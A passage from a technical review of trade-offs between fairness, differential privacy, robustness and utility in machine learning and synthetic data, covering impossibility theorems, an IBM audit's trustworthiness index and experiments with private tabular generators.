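All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Let x be the average score of positive cases and y that of negative cases. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p) when x ≠ 1. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, but p/(1 − p) differs if their base rates differ. Both groups can then satisfy the original equation only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all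 three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgment. If a generator produces synthetic data with the same base rate for both groups, a classifier could meet all three conditions on that data. But the conflict returns when the classifier scores real people, because the groups' base rates still differ. More records help only if they make prediction nearly perfect. Auditors who report a single fairness score have therefore chosen between incompatible criteria.

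### Why privacy burdens small groups

Differential privacy adds as much noise to the count of a small group as to the count of a large one. At ε = 0.1, the count is wrong by 10 people on average, which is 0.05% of a group of 20,000 but 50% of a group of 20. About one time in fifteen, the noise reduces the count of 20 to zero or below, and a generator that relies on the count may then leave the group out.

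Andrey and colleagues propose training a separate generator for each group. This keeps the overall privacy guarantee, because each person's data affect only one generator. However, they spend only 1% of the privacy budget on counting the people in each group. At ε = 1, each count is therefore off by 100 people on average. That error is harmless in a large census table, but it is five times the size of a group of 20.

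Small samples can cause unfairness even without privacy. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the data, chance variation in the sample can produce gaps between subgroups even when a perfect solution exists. Privacy makes this worse because the algorithm must also ignore some of the information in a small sample.

In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) proved a limit on differentially private classifiers. The limit also applies to classifiers trained on differentially private synthetic data, because they have the same privacy guarantee. The proof assumes a long-tailed population, with a few large subpopulations and very many tiny ones, such as patients with rare combinations of diagnoses. The tiny subpopulations together make up a fixed share of the population, and their number grows in proportion to the number of records, so each contributes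 only a few records however large the dataset becomes. Unfairness is measured as the error rate on the tiny subpopulations minus the overall error rate.

Their first theorem concerns differentially private algorithms with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on any subpopulation appearing more than once in the data. For some long-tailed populations, such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5%, but its error on the tiny subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. The overall error is low because the tiny subpopulations make up so little of the population.

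In an example from the same work, the algorithm flips each record's yes/no label with probability 0.475, which gives ε = 0.1, and then assigns each subpopulation the majority label among its records. The majority label is almost always correct for a subpopulation with 6,000 records, but for one with four records it is wrong about 46% of the time, which is only slightly better than random guessing.

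A second theorem drops the requirement of no mistakes on repeated subpopulations but guarantees a much smaller gap. With two equally likely labels and a fifth of the population in the tail, the guaranteed gap never exceeds 13 percentage points. The theorem relies on a lemma about rarely seen subpopulations. At ε = 0.1 and a small enough δ, any private algorithm has more than a one-in-six chance of mislabeling a subpopulation with fewer than six records. At ε = 1, the lemma does not apply to any subpopulation that appears in the data.

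The second theorem and its lemma assume that the label of one subpopulation gives no information about the label of any other. This is rarely true of patients. A model can learn about people with a rare combination of diagnoses from similar people who have one of those diagnoses. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may allow better trade-offs, and in their own tests some small groups suffered far more than others of similar size. The theorems therefore explain well how privacy can harm small groups, but they do not predict how much harm a given group will suffer.

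### Privacy with guaranteed fairness

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) reported cases in which differential privacy prevents a classifier from having exactly equal error rates across groups, even if the algorithm has access to data on the whole population. They also proved that a private algorithm can achieve approximately equal error rates with high probability while remaining useful.

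Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found an error in the impossibility proof and proved a stronger result. If an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) for any finite ε and guarantees an approximately fair classifier for every possible population, it can produce only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same label.

The proof relies on a property of pure differential privacy, which is that a slight change to the data cannot make a possible output impossible. A chain of slight changes connects any population to any other, so if the algorithm might output a certain classifier for one population, it might output it for all of them, and the classifier has to be fair in all of them. But a classifier that does not treat everyone the same accepts some person in one group and rejects some person in the other. It is grossly unfair on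 a population that Agarwal constructs almost entirely from copies of these two people, where the rejected one usually deserves acceptance and the accepted one usually does not.

Agarwal's theorem is compatible with the positive result of Cummings and colleagues because Agarwal requires approximate fairness with certainty, and Cummings and colleagues require it only with high probability. Allowing a small δ in the privacy guarantee also avoids the impossibility. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) designed two algorithms that combine this weaker privacy with equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. Practical systems usually allow a small δ and a small chance of failure, so the impossibility theorem rarely applies to them.

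Exact fairness can also rule out useful classifiers when privacy is not required. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, no classifier with exactly equal true positive rates is more accurate than a constant one. So when a private and exactly fair classifier is useless, privacy is not always the cause.

Other theorems show that the harm is limited. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) bounds how much fairness a classifier can lose through differential privacy. The bound is smaller when the non-private model is confident about its predictions in every group, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) gives a private algorithm that aims for equal acceptance rates across groups and bounds the remaining unfairness, though the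 bound depends on the size of the smallest group. These results are consistent with the idea that privacy and fairness conflict mainly because data is limited.

Privacy noise can even narrow a gap between groups. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied populations in which each group's positive and negative cases follow bell curves. They use Chernoff information to measure how easy it is to tell the two kinds of case apart, with higher values meaning easier. For bell curves of equal width, it is the squared distance between the two averages divided by eight times the variance. Adding noise to every record increases the variance. The table applies their formula to two of their examples, with noise of variance 1.

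| Example | Group 1, before → after | Group 2, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise widens the gap | 5.8 → 4.9 | 4.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 3.9 |
| Noise narrows the gap | 0.42 → 0.38 | 11.5 → 0.68 | 11.1 → 0.30 |

In both examples, noise harms group 2 most, whose values are more tightly clustered. The gap between the groups therefore widens if group 2 was already harder to classify and narrows if it was easier. Nichani and colleagues call the narrowing "fairness for free" and found that noise can sometimes give a smaller gap at the same accuracy. But noise makes both groups harder to classify, so much of the improvement comes from classifying the better-served group less accurately. Unlike DP-SGD, their model also adds noise directly to the records and trains a separate classifier for each group. DP-SGD clips gradients, which can cancel the extra weight that some fairness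 methods give to small groups.

### Accuracy and altered inputs

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a population in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust to altered inputs. In a hospital version of their example, each patient is either sick or healthy. One test is right 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot change its result enough to matter. There are also 10,000 weak measurements, each averaging 0.03 standard deviations above zero in sick patients and 0.03 below in healthy ones.

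A single weak measurement is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 identifies the sick patients more than 99% of the time. An attacker who lowers every measurement of a sick patient by 0.06 makes them look exactly like a healthy patient's. A classifier that uses the average is then almost always wrong, but one that uses only the strong test is still right 95% of the time.

A better classifier cannot avoid this. In ordinary data, the strong test and the weak measurements disagree for about 5% of patients, and the weak measurements are nearly always right. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must usually follow the weak measurements when the two disagree. But a successful attack makes most patients look like these cases, so the classifier follows the weak measurements when they are misleading. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with error at most δ on ordinary data has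 accuracy at most δ·p/(1 − p) under attack, where p is the reliability of the strong test. For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, that is 19%. The limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the population, so more data cannot remove it.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two examples from different classes are more than 2r apart, and an attacker can move an example by at most r, then a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible example is always right, even under attack, because the altered example is still closer to its own class. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one colour value, on a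 scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in the usual tests may change each value by only 0.031.

For such images, the definitions do not force a trade-off. Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in practice to training methods that fail to find the right kind of classifier or to generalise well from the training data. They prove that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a realistic number of images. Their argument is also much weaker for hospital records, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The classes are then not separate, and a conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues describe remains possible.

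### Corrupted training data and privacy

Privacy and robustness to corrupted training data support each other, because both require that a few rows have little effect on the result. Suppose an algorithm satisfies ε-DP for the replacement of one row, and gives a bad estimate on clean data with probability 0.1%. Replacing 10 rows multiplies that probability by at most e^(10ε). At ε = 0.1 this factor is 2.7, so the algorithm still gives a good estimate more than 99.7% of the time. But if someone replaces 1,000 of 20,000 rows (5%), the factor is e^100, and the guarantee is useful only if the original probability of a bad estimate was below e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

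Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, proved that conversion also works in the other direction, from robustness to privacy. Their method starts from a robust estimator, such as the median. For each possible answer t, it finds k(t), the smallest number of rows one must replace to make the estimator return t. It then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·k(t)/2).

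The method is private because replacing one patient changes every k(t) by at most one. It is accurate because a robust estimator gives a very wrong answer only after someone replaces many rows, so the method rarely draws such an answer.

Asi and colleagues proved that when there are few quantities to estimate, the best error under ε-DP matches, up to logarithmic factors, the best error achievable when an adversary corrupts about 1/ε rows. At ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10 rows. With many quantities, their bound on the private error is larger by a factor of about the number of quantities. The conversion may also be very slow, because finding k(t) can require searching through a huge number of altered tables.

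Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, used the same idea to obtain fast algorithms for some problems with many columns. One of these is learning a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a simple generative model for tables with numerical columns. With d columns, their algorithm comes within total variation distance α of the true distribution, given a number of rows on the order of

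d²/α² + d²/(αε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and terms for the probability of failure. The first term is the number of rows needed to learn the distribution without privacy, and the others are the additional rows needed for privacy. For 100 columns, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first term is 1 million, the second is 100,000 and the third is negligible. Privacy therefore adds roughly a tenth to the data requirement, if the omitted factors are similar across terms. The algorithm still works when a small fraction of the rows is corrupted, with an extra error roughly proportional to that fraction.

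In this case, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its fidelity, privacy and robustness to corrupted data are together nearly as good as theory allows. Earlier fast algorithms that were both private and robust needed at least on the order of d^3.5 rows, so the improvement came from a better method. Hopkins and colleagues claim equivalence only for sufficiently well-behaved estimation problems. Real patient tables are seldom Gaussian, and these proofs do not cover the neural networks that generate text and images.

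Robustness to altered inputs also has a mathematical link to privacy. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) showed that both fit one abstract definition, under which similar inputs must lead to similar distributions of outputs. The input is the whole training table for privacy, and a single record given to the trained classifier for robustness. Researchers can therefore use privacy techniques for robustness, such as adding noise to each record before classifying it. But training a model with DP does not automatically make it robust to altered inputs, because DP only limits the effect of changing a row in the training table.

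### The causal argument

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, argue that causal models can reduce or remove many of these conflicts. They describe fairness, privacy and robustness as requirements that a model's behaviour stay the same when something changes. For fairness, the change is to a protected attribute such as age; for privacy, it is the presence of one person's data; and for robustness, it is the environment, such as a new hospital. But a model can become more accurate on the training population by using every correlation available.

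On this view, ordinary methods cause needless losses because they suppress all correlations of a certain kind, including useful ones. A causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, lets developers block only the harmful paths. Binkyte and colleagues also cite work by Tople, Sharma and Nori, which found that causal models resist membership inference better because they rely less on accidental patterns in the training data.

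They illustrate the argument with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days. They treat the effect of age on readmission through laboratory results as legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through insurance type as unfair. Hospitals differ in their policies, which affect readmission, and in measurement quirks, which do not. The causal model uses only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital. It scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with only partial causal knowledge did better at a hospital absent from its training data.

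The simulation is weak evidence that causal models remove trade-offs, because its measures favour the causal model by construction. The fairness score depends on how much predictions change with insurance type, and changing an input that a model never receives cannot change its predictions. The privacy score measures how well an attacker can infer a patient's insurance type, so it tests neither membership inference nor differential privacy. The accuracy comparison is also uneven, because the causal model receives the hospital's identity, whereas the ordinary model must infer it from the measurement quirks. In the simulation's equations, insurance type has a large effect on readmission, so discarding it must lose some predictive information.

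The causal model does not achieve parity either, because it keeps the path from age to readmission through laboratory results. In the same equations, age affects the risk of readmission six times as strongly through this path as it does directly, so older and younger patients still receive different predictions on average. Keeping this path may be the right medical choice, but it settles the conflict between accuracy and parity by adopting another definition of fairness. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers every method of producing scores, so it still applies to the causal model. A causal model also cannot bring the hiring example below a distance of 0.15 while the group sizes stay the same.

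The argument is more convincing for conflicts that come from poor methods. In the simulation, adding noise to every column reduced accuracy, yet an attacker could still infer insurance type from the other columns. A method aimed at the unfair path discards less information. Binkyte and colleagues concede that some tensions will remain, including the one between strong privacy and utility, and that they tested only a single simulated population. They also warn that a wrong causal graph can make a model ignore the wrong information. For example, the hospital would need to know whether age affects readmission through the laboratory results or whether an unrecorded illness affects both the results and readmission, and it may not be able to tell from its table alone.

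## An audit of all five dimensions at once

Most of the proofs above concern two or three trust dimensions at a time. Belgodere and colleagues at IBM Research measured all five on the same synthetic datasets and combined the results into one number, the trustworthiness index. They posted the study in April 2023 and last revised it in June 2024. They wanted an audit that a company could submit to a regulator, and they argue that earlier tools covered only some of the dimensions. Their audit can compare datasets from different generators, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of one generator saved at different points in training.

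### From measurements to one index

Belgodere and colleagues began their audit by computing 231 metrics for each synthetic version of a table of job applicants: 19 for fidelity, 13 for privacy, 100 for utility, 75 for fairness and 24 for robustness. The utility metrics are four measures of predictive performance for each of five classifiers, with five random starting points per classifier. The fairness metrics are gaps between groups in the same classifiers' error rates. To test robustness, an attack replaces up to 30% of the entries in a record with similar values, choosing those that most increase the classifier's error.

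These metrics have different units, and for some, lower is better. The audit reverses the sign of those, then replaces each value with the share of candidates in the pool that do no better. Suppose four synthetic datasets have median distances of 2, 3, 5 and 9 to the nearest real rows. Their scores are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and would be the same if the last distance were 90, because the score is a rank. Belgodere and colleagues interpret it as a probability of complying with requirements, but a privacy score of 1.00 means only that no other candidate did better, and the best candidate may still be unsafe. The scores also depend on the pool, so adding or removing a candidate can reverse the order of two others.

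Next, the audit combines the M scores within each dimension into an index, π, by taking their geometric mean (the Mth root of their product). Every metric has the same weight, so the privacy index mostly reflects nearest-neighbour distances, which make up 12 of its 13 metrics. The other metric, the number of exact copies, has only a thirteenth of the weight. The method also ignores correlations between metrics. Belgodere and colleagues tried an alternative that accounts for them, which took about 1,700 seconds instead of 11 and changed about two of the top ten datasets.

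The user then chooses a trust profile, a set of weights ω that add up to 1, and the audit combines the five indices:

τ = exp(Σ ω_T · log π_T),

where T runs over the five dimensions. This is a weighted geometric mean, and it penalises uneven scores. With equal weights on two dimensions, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. An ordinary average would be 0.5 in both cases. Belgodere and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because they want a dataset to do well on one dimension and on the others, not on one or another.

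Finally, the audit ranks the candidates by τ. If there are several random splits of the real data into training and test rows, the user can also penalise volatility by ranking on

R = log τ̄ − α · log Δ,

where τ̄ is the geometric mean of the index over the splits and Δ is the average squared deviation from it. With α = 0, only the mean matters. With α = 0.1, cutting Δ to a tenth helps a generator as much as raising its mean index by 26%. R grows without limit as Δ approaches zero, so a consistently mediocre generator can overtake a better one that varies more.

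### Bank clients, job applicants and law students

Belgodere and colleagues audited synthetic versions of three tables. The first covers 45,211 bank clients. A classifier predicts who will open a term deposit, and clients under 30 are the protected group. The second covers 6,000 job applicants. A classifier predicts who will get a job, and fairness is measured between white and other applicants. The third covers 20,461 law-school candidates, with fairness measured between black and other candidates. The researchers randomly split each table five times and trained every generator from scratch on each split.

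Their own generator, TrustFormer, uses the same type of network as GPT chatbots but produces table rows, one entry at a time. They trained versions of it without differential privacy and with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and ε = 3. For each of ten trust profiles, they kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation data. They compared TrustFormer with two non-private generators and several differentially private ones.

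In the summary table, non-private data score higher on fidelity and utility, while private data score higher on privacy, fairness and robustness. These scores are averages over the TrustFormer versions in the detailed results.

| Data and training | Fidelity | Utility | Privacy | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, non-private | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Bank, ε = 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
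| Bank, ε = 1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Applicants, non-private | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Applicants, ε = 3 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Applicants, ε = 1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Only utility and privacy fit the pattern on both tables. On the bank data, private training at ε = 3 gave slightly higher fidelity than non-private training, and both private settings gave lower robustness. Private TrustFormers were also less fair on both tables. The difference on the bank data is too small to mean much, since the reported spread across splits was at least 0.12 for every version. On the applicant data, however, private training cut the fairness score by almost half.

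Private data scored higher on fairness largely because of another generator, DP-GAN. At ε = 3, it had the best fairness score on both tables, 0.60 for bank clients and 0.79 for applicants. But its fidelity was 0.07 and 0.04, and no generator had lower utility. A classifier that has learned almost nothing can hardly treat groups differently, so this is weak evidence that privacy improves fairness. Other experiments also disagree on whether it does, because they use different data and measures.

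Which model ranked first depended on both the profile and the dataset. On the bank data, a TrustFormer trained with ε = 1 ranked first under all six profiles that give privacy any weight, and a non-private one ranked first under the other four. On the applicant data, a private version ranked first under only two profiles, one covering privacy and utility and the other covering privacy, utility and robustness. With equal weights on all five dimensions, a private model ranked first on the bank data but not on the applicant data.

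A TrustFormer ranked first under every profile on both tables, but the comparison favoured it. Belgodere and colleagues picked TrustFormer checkpoints to suit each profile and did not do the same for the other generators. TrustFormers also made up 27 of the 35 candidates on the bank data. On the law-school data, TrustFormers fell behind other generators at α = 0 but led at α = 0.1. The researchers take this as a reason to account for uncertainty, but it also means the winner depended on the value of α, which they say they chose ad hoc.

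Their sample audit report on the law-school data also gives figures for one TrustFormer that cannot all describe the same classifier. It lists an F1 score (a measure of how well a classifier finds positive cases without raising false alarms) of 0.574 on normal records and 0.581 under attack, together with a drop of 0.376.

The auditors also report that debiased classifiers, which are trained to reduce gaps between groups, improved fairness for private synthetic data while maintaining utility, but the scores cannot establish this because the audit ranks each type of classifier separately. A debiased classifier's score shows only how one dataset compares with others under the same type of classifier, so the fairness scores would stay the same even if debiasing halved every group gap.

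### Intensive-care patients

MIMIC-III is a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients. Belgodere and colleagues used hourly measurements from the first 48 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, and measured fairness by ethnicity. All 16 candidates were TrustFormers, eight non-private and eight with ε = 3. They also differed in the checkpoint and in whether the generator drew each entry from all possible values or only from the 50 most likely. The table shows five of them, with the best score among all 16 in bold.

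| Version | Fidelity | Utility | Privacy | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (non-private) | **0.86** | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 2 (ε = 3) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 (non-private) | 0.37 | **0.67** | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 4 (ε = 3) | 0.15 | 0.22 | **1.00** | **0.83** | 0.46 |
| 5 (non-private) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.32 | **0.69** |

The best scores on the five dimensions belong to four different versions, so the choice depends on how the dimensions are weighted. With equal weights, the index of Version 1 is (0.86 × 0.61 × 0.49 × 0.44 × 0.52)^(1/5) = 0.57, the highest of the 16. If only privacy and utility count, Version 2 ranks first with √(0.89 × 0.40) = 0.60. If only utility counts, the index equals the utility score, and Version 3 ranks first.

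| Version | Equal weights | Privacy and utility | Utility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.57** | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.49 | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.49 | **0.67** |

Version 1 also ranked first under three other profiles that spread the weight over at least four dimensions, so a hospital with fairly balanced priorities would not need to set its weights precisely. If the other four dimensions share the rest equally, Version 2 overtakes Version 1 only when privacy has more than about 36% of the weight. But other versions ranked first under more lopsided profiles, and in total five versions ranked first under at least one of the ten profiles.

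On these scores, 13 of the 16 versions are on the Pareto front, so removing the dominated versions would eliminate only three. Some versions are on the front because of a small advantage. Version 3, for example, beats Version 1 by 0.06 on utility and is worse on the other four dimensions.

Such small differences may be due to chance. Belgodere and colleagues used a single fixed split of these records, taken from earlier research, and did not estimate uncertainty. Under a profile that weights utility, fairness and robustness equally, Version 3 beat Version 1 by only about 0.001. Another split could easily reverse that order. The results also cover only one type of generator, so they do not show whether a different type could beat Version 1 on all five dimensions.

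A checkpoint chosen for a profile could still do poorly under that profile. Belgodere and colleagues selected Version 4 for privacy and utility, but it ranked tenth of 16 under that profile on the test data. One reason may be that they select checkpoints on validation data, where performance can differ. They also use an ordinary weighted average to select them instead of the geometric mean, so a very high privacy score can more easily make up for poor utility.

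A classifier trained on the real records scored 0.44 for utility, 0.07 for fairness and 0.67 for robustness. Every synthetic version scored higher on fairness, and Version 5 scored higher on all three. Belgodere and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can improve on real data. This is possible, but they compared 16 synthetic datasets with one real dataset, which gave 16 chances for a higher score, and only Version 5 scored higher on all three dimensions.

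### Clinical notes, card fraud and photographs

Belgodere and colleagues also trained BioGPT-Large, a language model for biomedical text, on 423,015 notes about patients, without differential privacy. They audited its output after 3, 5, 7 and 9 epochs, or passes through the notes. For each audit, they generated equal numbers of notes for patients who died and patients who survived, then trained a classifier on these notes to predict death. They measured fairness for Asian patients but did not measure robustness.

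| Epochs | Fidelity | Utility | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The checkpoint after 9 epochs ranks first on utility alone. The one after 7 epochs ranks first on utility and fairness together, and on all four dimensions with equal weights. Belgodere and colleagues recommend the checkpoint after 7 epochs because they consider fairness especially important here. But a hospital would need to know how much it is giving up, which is hard to judge from ranks among four candidates. The privacy scores of 4/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4 only rank the checkpoints, so the model after 9 epochs might leak slightly more than the model after 3, or far more. The hospital also cannot tell from the utility scores how many more deaths the classifier would fail to predict.

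For card fraud, they reported predictive performance directly. The dataset has 24 million transactions by 20,000 users, and even the "real" transactions came from a rule-based simulator. One network turns the transactions into lists of numbers, which a classifier uses to detect fraud. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fraudulent and legitimate transactions. If fraud is rare, a classifier that never flags anything gets about 0.5.

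With no privacy protection, the classifier scored 0.88 when trained on real transactions and 0.79 when trained on synthetic ones. Belgodere and colleagues then made the generator private by adding noise to its probabilities as it produced each entry. At every privacy budget up to ε = 20, the classifier scored between 0.45 and 0.51, which is probably too low to be useful. At ε = 50 it reached 0.70 in the best case, but e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The noise formula also seems to spread the budget over one sequence of ten transactions, while the classifier trains on 800,000, so the budget for the whole dataset would be even larger.

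The experiment tested only one way of making the generator private, so it does not show that privacy must reduce performance this much. Training the generator with DP-SGD might have worked better. With ε = 200, the noisy synthetic data beat the non-private synthetic data in five of six settings, perhaps because a little noise prevents overfitting, as Belgodere and colleagues suggest. Chance may also explain much of this advantage. With real transactions, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when the network that processes them had a looser privacy budget (ε = 10 instead of 3), although less noise should help.

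For photographs, the audit used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, to measure utility, robustness to random noise and accuracy on a newer test set whose images differ somewhat from the training images. A classifier trained on the real photographs identified 74.9% of test images correctly, compared with 54.8% for one trained on 1.2 million generated images. Adding half as many generated images as real ones to the training set reduced accuracy on clean images slightly, to 74.5%, but raised it from 48.8% to 49.8% under the heaviest noise. Adding equal numbers left accuracy under that noise at 48.8%. Every classifier was less accurate on the newer test set, but the pattern was similar. Accuracy on that set under the heaviest noise was 34.8% with real images alone, 35.4% with half as many generated images added and 34.1% with equal numbers. Adding synthetic images may therefore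 improve robustness slightly, but adding more did not increase the gain.

### What the privacy scores measure

One of the intensive-care versions with ε = 3 scored only 0.12 for privacy, while Version 4, with the same budget, scored 1.00. Only one of the 16 versions, a non-private one, scored lower. The version that scored 0.12 also had the highest fidelity of the private versions, 0.64. This is probably because the privacy index rewards distance from the training records. A generator that has learned the general pattern well produces many records that resemble real ones, even if it has copied none of them. This resemblance raises the fidelity score and lowers the privacy score, so part of the measured conflict follows from the audit's definitions.

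The formal privacy guarantee is also incomplete, because the stated ε covers only the training. Belgodere and colleagues choose a checkpoint by comparing its output with the real records, and that choice can reveal something about the patients.

The sample report on the law-school data includes a warning of 17.07% "real data leakage" for a TrustFormer with ε = 1, compared with 0.82% for a non-private generator. These figures appear to be rates of exact copies. But the table has only 11 columns, so many candidates may have identical rows. A model with ε = 1 is unlikely to have memorised more than 3,000 individual rows, so most of the matches are probably common combinations of values.

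A similar problem affects an experiment in which Belgodere and colleagues trained a generator on the bank data, then trained each new generator on the previous one's output. Fidelity collapsed and the privacy index rose, while utility fluctuated around its initial level, which was not high. Later generators were trained only on synthetic data, so their output cannot reveal more about the real clients than the first synthetic dataset did. But the index does not measure how much less it reveals, because the index also rises when the synthetic records become less realistic.

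Belgodere and colleagues compared their privacy index with a membership inference attack, DOMIAS, on three generators for the bank data. DOMIAS estimates how likely a record is under the synthetic distribution and under a reference distribution built from other data, then uses the ratio to guess whether the record was in the training data (*Neighborhood Watch*, 2026). The attack and the index ranked the three generators in the same order. This is weak support for the index, since two random rankings of three agree one time in six. The attack also barely worked, scoring between 0.503 and 0.512, where random guessing scores 0.5.

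Synthetic data looks less private under stronger attacks. For one generator and a US census table, Yao and colleagues found no correlation between the success of attacks on individual records and the mean distance from synthetic records to the nearest training record, which is one of the metrics in the privacy index. In one case, the training table had a single person whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained with that person's record produced the value in 92% of synthetic datasets, and generators trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value could conclude that the person was in the training data, even though the synthetic records containing it were not the closest to that person's record.

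Belgodere and colleagues' privacy index also measures only the distance to training records, without the usual comparison with records that the generator never saw. It therefore cannot distinguish a generator that has memorised the training records from one that has learned the general pattern well. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) points out that, without this comparison, distances to real data may be an unreliable sign of leakage. Belgodere and colleagues note that users can add membership inference attacks to the index. Doing so could change the rankings under any profile that gives privacy much weight.

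## Experiments with generated tables of personal records

The IBM audit compared finished datasets that often differed in several ways at once. Other researchers have varied only the privacy budget or the fairness method, which makes it easier to tell what causes a loss.

### How private generators change group sizes

In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) trained three private generators with privacy budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 100 and checked whether common and rare kinds of record kept their shares in the generated data. One table was Adult, a sample from the 1994 US census in which 24% of people earned more than $50,000 a year. Another held 49,983 Texas hospital discharges, split into stays of under a week and longer stays, with 19.5% in the smaller class.

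PrivBayes, which adds noise to counts and builds a table from them, made the two classes' shares more equal as ε fell. PATE-GAN usually increased the larger class's share. DP-WGAN, a neural network trained with DP-SGD, roughly kept the real shares at every ε above 0.1.

PrivBayes probably favours rare records because it replaces negative counts with zero. Suppose noise adds or subtracts 50 with equal probability. A true count of 2 then becomes either 52 or 0, averaging 26, while a count of 2,000 still averages 2,000. PATE-GAN instead trains several networks on separate parts of the real data and has them vote, with noise, on whether a generated record looks real. Ganev and colleagues suggest that these networks are trained mostly on common records and so recognise those best.

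As ε fell, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more precision on the smaller class, whether the generator had made the class sizes more or less equal.

In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested generators on six tables of 1,000 to 150,000 records, with ε at 1, 5 and 10. One generator, DP-TVAE, is a private version of a network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. On the Adult table, it reduced the share of high earners from 23.9% to 3.1% at ε = 1 and to below 0.1% at ε = 5. At ε = 5, the rarer class nearly vanished from five of the six tables. The loss was often worse with less noise, so noise alone cannot explain it. Training on equal numbers from both classes prevented the loss but meant discarding much of the larger class.

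Their other private generator, DP-CTGAN, usually kept the class shares closer to the real ones and lost utility more gradually. They measured utility by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5. On Adult, a classifier scored 0.82 when trained on real data and 0.78 when trained on DP-CTGAN's output without noise. With noise, the score fell to 0.73 at ε = 10, 0.71 at ε = 5 and 0.68 at ε = 1.

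Much of the loss of fidelity came from changes that privacy required besides adding noise. Ordinary CTGAN divides each numerical column into ranges based on its values, which leaks information, so DP-CTGAN uses equal ranges. On a table of credit-card clients, the similarity of single columns to the real ones was 0.85 for ordinary CTGAN, 0.67 for DP-CTGAN without noise and 0.64 at ε = 1. A better private way of dividing the columns might recover some of the lost fidelity at the same ε.

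Zuo and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks. These succeeded between 41% and 55% of the time, about as often as guessing, even against generators without differential privacy. Each attack targeted a single planted record, so these results do not show that the other records were safe.

### Group size, complexity and noise

Andrey and colleagues separated three causes of unequal fidelity by constructing data with known properties. Each table had 40,000 records and six yes/no columns, one of which divided the records into two groups. The groups were the same size at first. The researchers then reduced one group to 10% of the records, made its pattern more complex by letting one column depend on three others instead of two, or did both.

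With every generator tested, small size alone was enough to put a group at a disadvantage. Even PrivBayes at ε = 100, which was nearly perfect overall, always produced slightly worse results for the smaller group.

Complexity also caused gaps between groups of equal size. MST, a generator that links columns in a tree, nearly always produced worse data for the more complex group, because a tree cannot represent a column that depends on several others at once. A generator that allows richer links could fix this, but more records would not. The disadvantages added up when a group was both small and complex. In that case, AIM, a more flexible generator, tended to choose links that suited the larger group but were too simple for the smaller one.

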